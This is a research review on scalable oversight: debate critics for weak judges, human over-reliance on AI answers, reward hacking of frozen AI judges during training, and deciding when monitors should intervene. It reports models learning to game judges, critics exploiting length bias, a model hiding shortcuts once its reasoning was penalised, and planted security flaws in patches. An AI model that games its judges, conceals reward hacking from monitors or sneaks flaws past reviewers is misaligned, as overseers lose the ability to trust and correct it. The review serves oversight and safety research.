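The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by making judges better at recognising wrong answers. The gain depended on the judge's instructions. In the first pairing, it fell from 14 points to 7.3 when the instructions were simpler. A single message from the critic did as well as a longer exchange.

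In the other two pairings, the judges tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. The checking rates come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, so the gpt-oss judge checked far less often even when it was right. Its score hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed.

The critics in these two pairings were also no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had little to add. Because both problems occurred together, five pairings can't show which matters more.

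*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers, describes a case where the critic helped the judge catch a bug. A program had to build a tree (a branching structure of connected points) with n points, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a required total s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge checked this itself, then tried n = 3 and s = 3, which the program accepted although the smallest possible total is 5. Without the critic, the same judge had gone through the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program.

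In a failure from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, producing a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case. The table looked like evidence of checking, and only a comparison with the program showed that it wasn't.

Successful criticism can also make the choice of judge less important. In the first pairing, Elasky and colleagues tried two judges and two sets of instructions. Scores ranged from 66.1 to 80.1 out of 100 when the judge saw only the answer, but from 84.6 to 84.7 when it also saw the critic's opening message. The higher scores are good for accuracy, but the narrow range suggests that the critic largely determined how well the judges did. A developer would have to compare the judges' verdicts case by case to find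 out whether they still disagreed on individual answers.

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the main experiment because models in trial debates often reached right answers through nonsensical steps, so a correct answer was poor evidence of sound reasoning. They suspected the models had memorised the answers, so they tried olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the same thing happened. In one example, the critic accepted an unproven claim that the whole solution depended on, and the final number happened to be correct.

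If the judge can vote only on the final number, a critic who exposes a false step gives the judge no reason to reject that number. The judge can be right about every answer and still have no influence on the reasoning. Elasky and colleagues suggest marking solutions against a list of requirements, so that a faulty step can lower the model's score.

These experiments tested verdicts on finished answers, without training any model on the results, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did.

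### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Human judges may check a helper's claims and still become more convinced of a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in which people knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the smaller task, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

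Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, though in an unplanned analysis it helped when the model was wrong. People who overcame a wrong answer often did so by getting the model to contradict itself, which would fail against a model that is consistently wrong.

The longer study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants gave their initial view, read an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. For half of the participants, GPT-4 also wrote a list of points to look up to help them test its answer.

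The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a beginner in a useful direction. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the conclusion more whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

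Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were also right 73% of the time, but their individual scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled both strong and weak judges towards its own accuracy of 75%. If so, replacing a weak judge with a strong one would change fewer outcomes, and the average would not show it. The comparison is only suggestive, because this group was small and not randomly assigned.

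Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a model did better than either people or the model alone. They think many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues caution that their own results concern simple forms of help and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

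### What to record

The share of cases that reach people can change without anyone deciding to change it. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but the share of results that a fixed rule would send to a person ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

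The lowest figure came from a set-up in which the model reasoned before answering. Its scores were almost always close to 1, even for labels that disagreed with the human ones. The scores may have come from a point before the final answer, so they may not have measured confidence in that answer. A developer should therefore record the share again after every change to the model, its instructions or the routing rule. Separate figures for each subject would show whether a particular kind of case no longer reaches people.

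The developer can estimate how many mistakes never reach a person by having people check a random sample of the cases that the AI rater settled. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used this approach on data from clinical trial documents. Two experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and a random 24 of the others. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 low-confidence items and all 24 of the random ones.

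A clean sample of 24 is weak evidence, however. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 7.6% of the confident labels were wrong (125 ÷ 1,638), and a sample of 24 would contain none of them about 15% of the time. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include some. The people who check the sample also need more skill or time than the ordinary raters, because otherwise many of their disagreements with the AI will be their own mistakes.

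Accuracy is a poor guide to whether judges test what the helper tells them. Suppose an AI rater is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who approves everything will also be right on 900. A more careful reviewer might catch 50 of the 100 mistakes, wrongly overrule 45 correct labels and be right on 905. The careful reviewer has changed 95 outcomes and the other none, yet their accuracy differs by only half a percentage point.

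A list of approvals and rejections isn't enough either, because an approval after a real review looks the same as a rubber stamp (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026). The developer can ask judges for a verdict before they see the helper's, then record how often and in which direction they change their minds. Asking first also tends to reduce over-reliance on the helper. For a sample of cases, somebody should then check whether the judge opened the cited source, ran the program or worked through an example. The developer can also plant known errors to test whether judges are paying attention.

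Elasky and colleagues recommend checking two things before using a critic on a new kind of task: whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge alone, and whether the judge tests the critic's objections. If either check fails, they don't expect more rounds of argument to help.

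## What training does to the judge's approval

When Elasky and colleagues tested critics, they did not train the models on the judge's verdicts. Once a developer uses those verdicts as reward, training changes the model and the work it submits, so a judge who was reliable before training may no longer be.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Of its 400 wrong answers, 350 contain obvious mistakes and 50 look plausible. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the plausible ones. Suppose training then teaches the model only to make its wrong answers look plausible, although it could also earn more reward by getting more questions right.

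| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Obvious mistakes accepted | 35 of 350 | None left |
| Plausible mistakes accepted | 45 of 50 | 360 of 400 |
| All answers accepted | 620 (62%) | 900 (90%) |
| Accepted answers that are right | 87% | 60% |

Training raises the judge's approval rate from 62% to 90%, although the judge applies the same standard throughout. Before training, the judge's approval is good evidence that an answer is right. Afterwards, the judge approves nine in ten right answers and nine in ten wrong ones, so its verdict gives no information about whether an answer is right.

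The verdicts still have a large effect because they determine what the model learns. But they push it towards whatever looks right to this judge. If the judge adopted a stricter standard, the model might learn only to appear to meet it. MONA would not prevent this, since a whole answer can count as one step and win approval by itself.

### Training against a judge that never changes

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this effect on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts become the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a smaller one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, which was not itself trained. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that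 level and soon passed it, so the judge was then weaker than the model it supervised.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

The main debate version added a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both. In a longer version, the solver could reply to the critic before the vote.

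The researchers had the right answer to every problem, but in all of these versions they used it only to measure what happened. For comparison, they trained a model directly on the right answers, which gave a rough upper limit.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A judge who is always right has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In the invented example, the MCC falls from 0.71 to 0. Accuracy is less informative because a judge who accepts every answer scores well whenever most answers are right. Kenton and colleagues treated a fall in MCC during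 training as reward hacking.

In the baseline, reward kept rising while the MCC steadily fell. The solver's accuracy rose at first and then declined. The solver learned several ways of influencing the judge that had nothing to do with mathematics, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

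With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Two points is a small gain, but comparing peaks favors the baseline. Finding the peak requires the right answers, so on a task without them, a developer would probably train past it and end up with a worse model. Training past the peak did much less damage with a critic.

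The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run on right answers. The researchers trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and the solver learned from only half of each batch, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. To check whether the debaters were still improving, they pitted earlier versions of the solver and critic against later ones. Neither clearly improved after about 40% of the training, which suggests debate had reached a fairly stable state by then.

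It is still unclear why debate keeps the judge reliable. Debate also achieved much lower accuracy than training on right answers, and Kenton and colleagues could not explain that gap either.

### Weaker judges and other remedies

The baseline deteriorated faster when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Adding a critic helped, but the weakened judge with a critic was still much less reliable than the ordinary judge with one. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the loss. The weakened judge then produced a solver almost as accurate as the one the ordinary judge produced with a critic alone. The extra reply made no difference for the ordinary judge.

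Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. One showed the judge a pair of solutions and asked for the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would make the errors in an incorrect one easier to see. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit the baseline judge. The other required the solver to write in short numbered steps to make its work easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format made the mathematics harder to do.

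Reward also overrode written instructions. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and others to present the strongest case against whatever they read. By late in training, both kinds behaved the same way and rarely conceded, because both earned more when the judge rejected the solution. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It soon ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. That is reassuring, but an instruction is much easier to train away than a habit the model has learned.

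### Why the critic needed a word limit

With no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections. The judge favoured length, so the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic already had an advantage because it could adapt its objections to the solution, whereas the solver had to write a solution that would survive any objection. The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a critic would learn to exploit the judge if nothing restrained it.

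A hundred words may be enough to point out a wrong sum, but explaining a subtle error in a long proof can take more. A word limit that prevents empty objections can therefore also exclude correct ones, so whoever sets the limit affects which faults the judge can hear about.

Even under a limit, the critics mixed real objections with exaggerated claims and quibbles about how the problem was worded. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team says it can tolerate some of this because the developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the solver's first answer. A critic may therefore argue unfairly as long as the solver ends up correct and well behaved. But the team did not find the critic's tricks reassuring, since a judge who falls for them may also overlook real flaws.

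The researchers also tried to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. When they rewarded the critic for labelling solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

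All of these results come from problems with one definite answer. On a question of taste or policy, a judge has less to check an argument against and may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also using mathematics and a weak judge. Their solver became more accurate during debate training, as Kenton's did, but their judge became less reliable. The critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

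Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the solver only has to receive more reward, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solver's answers are right, the judge's verdict is correct only 42% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9), and the MCC is about 0.18. But the average reward for a right answer is still three times that for a wrong one, so training favours right answers. If the critic became persuasive enough to make the judge accept both equally often, training would no longer favour right answers.

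The type of error the judge makes therefore matters, because accepting bad work teaches the model to produce more of it, while rejecting good work slows learning.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems before training, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave it something to learn. The problems Kenton and colleagues used were harder and left plenty of room to improve at both solving and criticising. The experiments also used different models and different rules for the critic, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Both experiments show that training with a critic can improve the solver without producing an honest critic.

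### How quickly judges fail

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school mathematics against frozen judges from several model families. The judges had neither the correct answers nor a critic to help them. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, over 150 training steps. Both columns refer to the same 200 held-out problems.

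| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Accuracy rose by no more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of a model and a judge. Training on right answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason that model didn't improve more. The smaller model made no clear progress even with right answers, so its flat accuracy under the strongest judge may be little evidence against that judge. But the model's difficulty learning is a weaker explanation for why its accuracy fell under the weaker judges.

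The wrong solutions that judges accepted were mostly ordinary and fluent. In one, which the strongest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang compared judges by how much of their initial resistance to wrong answers they lost. A judge who goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has lost half of that resistance (40 ÷ 80). In nine of the 12 pairings, the judge had lost 30% of it within about 23 steps, or about 1,500 training answers.

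Judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training generally lost less resistance in the end, and within each family the larger judge lost less. Size was a poor predictor across families, though. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the smaller model eventually reduced the Qwen judge's resistance by 37%, the Llama judge's by 67% and the OLMo judge's by 85%.

Wang also asked whether how fast a judge gives way depends on the judge itself or on how far its ability exceeds the model's. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model gave way sooner, in one case 3.5 times as fast. That counts against the lead being what determines the speed, but 12 pairings were too few to settle the question. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the study can't show what happens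 when a model is far more capable than its judge.

### Predicting which weakness a model will exploit

A developer who tests a judge before training will usually find several kinds of bad answer that it accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, asked which of these a model would exploit first. Their prediction uses two rates:

exposure = answers per step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

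With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that passes 95% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7. The first pattern is likely to become dominant sooner, even though the second exposes a worse fault in the judge.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges and 14 known patterns. The model exploited its judge in 12 of these runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. Six later runs also matched predictions recorded in advance.

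The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether models would learn to exploit it. The same starting models trained against two judges, one with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% and the other with 93.3%. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge was worse at rejecting a few kinds of answer. Models rarely wrote these before training, so they hardly affected its accuracy score.

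Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method scored answers in groups of eight and rewarded each according to how it compared with the rest of its group. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only success in its group, so it gets a lot of credit. On an easy problem, its group also contains correct answers, so the same accepted answer counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems. This is discouraging because people need the most help judging hard problems.

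Fixing one fault gave limited protection. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, but the model exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited before. In two other runs, they blocked that pattern, and the model found another after a delay of 10 or 20 steps.

The method works only for patterns that are already listed. The starting model also produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its training data to get any exploitation within 300 steps. Their judges could compare each answer with a correct one, which probably made it hard for an ordinary wrong solution to win approval. Wang's judges had no correct answer to compare against, and the models won their approval with ordinary arithmetic mistakes that no list of suspicious patterns would contain.

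### What happened when Google trained on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it will take a shortcut instead of solving the task, a judge who reads the reasoning can catch it. Developers might therefore penalise the model for such reasoning. Google estimated the effect of pressure on written reasoning by analysing an existing training run in which the reasoning had influenced the reward.

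Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

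If the 26% rise in these features means 26% more shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start of training had become 126 by the end. The number the model took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a great improvement, even though shortcuts had become more common and harder to detect.

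In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop discussing them in the main run. The main run was small and not part of training any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

The model's reasoning was useful to a judge partly because the model had nothing to gain by changing it, which was no longer true once the reasoning was used in training. The same can happen to any visible sign of good work, such as a citation or an admission of doubt, once it affects the reward. A developer who wants to keep using such a sign to detect problems should leave it out of the reward.

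### Compare approval with independent results

Rising approval means little by itself, because a model that is really improving will also gain approval. The warning sign is approval diverging from a separate measure of results. Under Wang's three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, approval of the smaller model rose by 34 points while its accuracy fell by eight. A developer can watch for this by setting aside some tasks with known answers, testing the model on them at regular intervals, and plotting approval and accuracy together. Neither the tasks nor the scores should influence the reward, or the model may learn to satisfy this measure too.

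The set of tasks has to be large enough to detect a fall in accuracy. With 200 problems, each of Wang's accuracy figures had a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a real fall of five points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 2,000 problems, the standard error would be about one point. Some tasks should also be hard, since Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems.

Where no right answers exist, the debate paper suggests training with a small model and a small judge, and using a much more capable judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. The two judges may share some mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a right answer. If they disagree more often as training goes on, people should examine those cases first. The small judge may be accepting work that only looks good, or, as in Wells and colleagues' experiment,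 it may be rejecting good work because a critic has learned to talk it out of the right verdict.

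## Check that stepping in still helps

A judge can stay accurate throughout training and still be unable to improve the outcome. Suppose a monitor, a judge that watches an AI agent while it works, correctly warns that the agent is about to fail. The warning helps only if someone can still get a better outcome by stepping in than by leaving the agent alone.

Many oversight systems estimate how likely an agent is to fail and step in when the estimate passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this estimate answers the wrong question. They distinguish two quantities:

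failure probability = P(the task fails | the agent continues)

value of intervening = expected result if the overseer steps in − expected result if the agent continues

The paper's example has two cases with the same risk score, 0.82. In Case A, a more capable system could take over and finish the task. In Case B, nobody can finish it any more. The table below uses the paper's scoring, in which success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0. A handoff subtracts 0.05 and each step subtracts 0.01. The table assumes the agent would fail in both cases and that whoever carries on takes five more steps.

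| Case | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Value of handing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.95 |
| B | −1.05 | −1.10 | 0 | −0.05 |

The overseer should hand off in Case A and quit in Case B, but the two cases have identical scores, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 0.8 triggers a handoff in both, and a threshold of 0.9 lets both run to failure.

### Replaying an agent from the same point

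Ordinary records show only what happened after the action the overseer took. To find out what the other actions would have achieved, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands. They replayed each run to a chosen point, checking that each step matched the original. From there they tried every available action: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. They used the results to train a controller. In use, the controller picks one action based only on the run so far, without trying the others.

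They tried each action only once from each point, so an action could have looked best by chance. When they repeated continuing and handing off five times from 72 points, the best action changed at only 4.2% of those points.

The researchers measured bad decisions by regret, the average gap between the results of the best available action and the action chosen. They then kept the monitor's inputs and learning method fixed and changed only what it learned to predict.

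| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| The result if the agent continued | 0.451 |
| The value of intervening | 0.152 |
| Whether the handoff would succeed | 0.124 |
| The result of handing off | 0.094 |
| The results of continuing and handing off, separately | 0.069 |

The value of intervening did worse than the result of handing off because it is a difference between two results, which isn't enough to determine when to quit. A value of −0.05 could mean that both actions would go well or, as in Case B, that both would go badly. The last row avoids this problem by keeping the two results separate, but it also needed a different rule for choosing between actions.

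More accurate probabilities did not reduce regret. A risk score is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% do fail. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. (They pooled the runs for this test, so 0.318 can't be compared with the table.) The recalibration changed the scores but kept the cases in the same order, so it could not separate Case A from Case B. Such cases were common. Where a learned risk score was above 0.7, handing off was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48%.

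### Live use, and where the gain was small

The researchers next tested controllers on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff.

| Policy | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Hand off when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Choose by the predicted effect of each action | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |

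The last controller completed more tasks with fewer handoffs. Because a failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it, the controller's average score was only slightly better than the −0.010 it would have gotten by quitting every task after one step. Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better moments. The agents were small models with seven or eight billion parameters.

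The gain was smaller on other tasks. In simulated science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On school mathematics it fell only from 0.423 to 0.394. On questions that draw on several documents it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, which could be chance. For both kinds of question, stepping in meant asking the same model to work out its answer again.

To test whether this weak remedy was the problem, the researchers recalculated the results as if stepping in always produced the right answer. The advantage over failure prediction rose from 0.028 to 0.127 in mathematics, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the other questions. The weak remedy therefore probably limited the gain in mathematics. On the other questions, the risk score may already have been nearly good enough.

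If stepping in always works, a perfect risk score is all the overseer needs. In this test, a right answer obtained by stepping in was worth 0.9 after penalties, and continuing with failure probability p was worth 1 − 1.5p. The overseer should therefore step in whenever p is above 1/15.

### Late warnings, irreversible actions and weak substitutes

Agents had 20 steps to finish each household task. If the expert needs eight steps to finish a task, it can rescue the agent after step 12 but not after step 13. A monitor that recognises a failure after step 13 may be just as accurate as one that recognises it after step 12, but its warning comes too late for the expert to finish the task.

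A warning can also arrive after the agent has solved the problem itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78. An overseer who responds slowly may interrupt an agent that has already recovered. Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so we can't tell from their data when waiting would have been better.

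Irreversible actions can leave the overseer with nothing useful to do. The expert in the household tasks sometimes failed because no plan could succeed from the state the agent had left. A monitor may correctly report that an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, but a handoff won't bring the file back. The overseer needs to judge actions like this before the agent takes them.

Even when there is time, the replacement may be no better than the original. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested two responses to the same kind of alarm about a programming agent. Restarting from scratch raised the share of issues resolved from 66.6% to 66.8%, while a more sophisticated restart raised it to 71.8%. In the household tasks, Zhang and colleagues also tried an expert that stopped after two or three steps. Monitors that predicted a single effect of this short intervention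 no longer beat failure prediction. Only the monitor that predicted both results separately beat it.

A retry works if the agent was unlucky, but not if the task is beyond it. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found that alarms on programming agents mostly fail to distinguish these cases. They tested how often a score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one. Scores from monitors that read the agent's work did so about 62% of the time, compared with 92% for a score based only on how many other models had failed the same task. Of 994 failures by seven models, 448 were on tasks that none of the seven solved, so switching between those models would not have helped. The monitors were fairly simple, and better ones might detect more from the run.

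### When stepping in does harm

An intervention can also derail an agent that was about to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, calculate the overall effect as follows:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Suppose an agent working alone fails a share p of its tasks, and stepping in rescues a share r of those failures but spoils a share d of the successes. Stepping in helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on household tasks, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the calculated gain in the success rate was about 4.5 percentage points. At the same r and d, an agent that failed only half of its tasks would have lost 22 points.

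On questions that draw on several documents, one model's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when a critic could undo its latest action and make it try again. The critic predicted this model's failures well, ranking failing work as riskier than successful work about 90% of the time. Nearly all the harm on these questions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Acting on every warning as early as possible is therefore not a safe way to deal with late warnings.

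An average success rate can hide how many tasks an intervention rescues and how many it spoils. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated information and compared runs from the same point, with and without an instruction to look at its surroundings again. Looking again rescued 17 of 106 tasks and spoiled 10. When the agent's information was already correct, looking again rescued two tasks and spoiled six.

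In another test, having the agent look again rescued ten tasks. Eight of those were also rescued when the researchers hid what the agent would have seen, so what it saw doesn't explain most of the rescues. A remedy's effect therefore needs to be measured, even when there is a plausible explanation of why it should work.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

The systems described so far produce a warning and leave the response to a separate rule. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes Calibrated Collective Oversight, which uses the overseers' scores to decide which action the agent may take.

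At each step, the agent has several possible actions and scores how useful each would be, U(a). One action, a₀, is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Overseers then score every action, and the system adds up how far their scores differ from those they gave the fallback:

Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets how cautious it is. After each action it observes the harm done, ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusts its caution:

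new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The developer chooses α, the acceptable average rate of harm, and η, the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a full violation raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one violation, a rate of one violation in 20 actions, or 5%.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average harm over the first n actions:

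average harm ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

λ₀ is the starting level of caution, and λ̄ is the level at which the fallback always wins. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/n, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The proof assumes that the fallback never causes harm, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, and that the system observes the harm after each action. Random errors in measuring harm average out, and a bounded delay matters less over time. But if the measurement consistently misses some harm, the true rate of harm can stay above the target. The fallback can also cause harm once an agent has done something irreversible. For example, stopping halfway through moving a hospital's records may be worse than finishing.

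In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 programming issues. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project. The fallback was the patch Sonnet had spent the least effort on.

| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
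|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but it accepted many flawed patches relative to the number of extra issues it solved. With a target of 5%, it solved 43 issues, compared with 36 for the fallback, and accepted 15 flawed patches.

With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% in one of two text-based games with moral choices, with no loss of reward. In the other, they fell from 30% to 12%, but the agent lost about a fifth of its reward. The same model that played the games also identified the violations, in separate calls, so it may have missed some of its own violations.

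The design gives overseers less control than its name suggests. Suppose an overseer who scores from 0 to 10 reverses its standard completely, so that every score q becomes 10 − q. The penalty stays the same:

|(10 − q(a)) − (10 − q(a₀))| = |q(a) − q(a₀)|

Judge control is zero for these two opposite standards. An action that every overseer considers much better than the fallback also gets a large penalty. The overseers affect which actions get through, but whoever sets α and defines harm has more control over how often harm occurs. Overman and Bayati add that a limit on the long-run average is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, since one disaster may barely change the average.

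### What to establish before relying on a monitor

A developer should first list what the overseer can do when a warning arrives, including quitting, and which of those actions remain possible after each irreversible step. The developer should then time the whole response, from the agent's error to the moment the remedy takes effect. If the response usually takes ten steps and rescue usually becomes impossible after five, the monitor needs to warn earlier or the agent needs to pause for approval.

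The developer also needs to measure the effect of each action. Replay gives the clearest comparison, and it also works for verdict-change tests, which alter the judge's verdict instead of the response. Where replay is impossible and failures do little harm, the developer can act on a random half of the warnings and compare the results with those from the other half.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention to estimate how many failures the intervention rescues and how many successes it spoils. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, 50 tasks will include about five successes, too few to estimate well how many the intervention spoils. The developer should repeat the trial for each new agent or type of task, because the same intervention can help one and harm another.

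If the trial shows that stepping in causes more failures than it prevents, a better monitor may not be worth building. For the model whose success rate fell to 38%, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have added 4 percentage points, while letting the model finish two attempts and always choosing the better one would have added 11.

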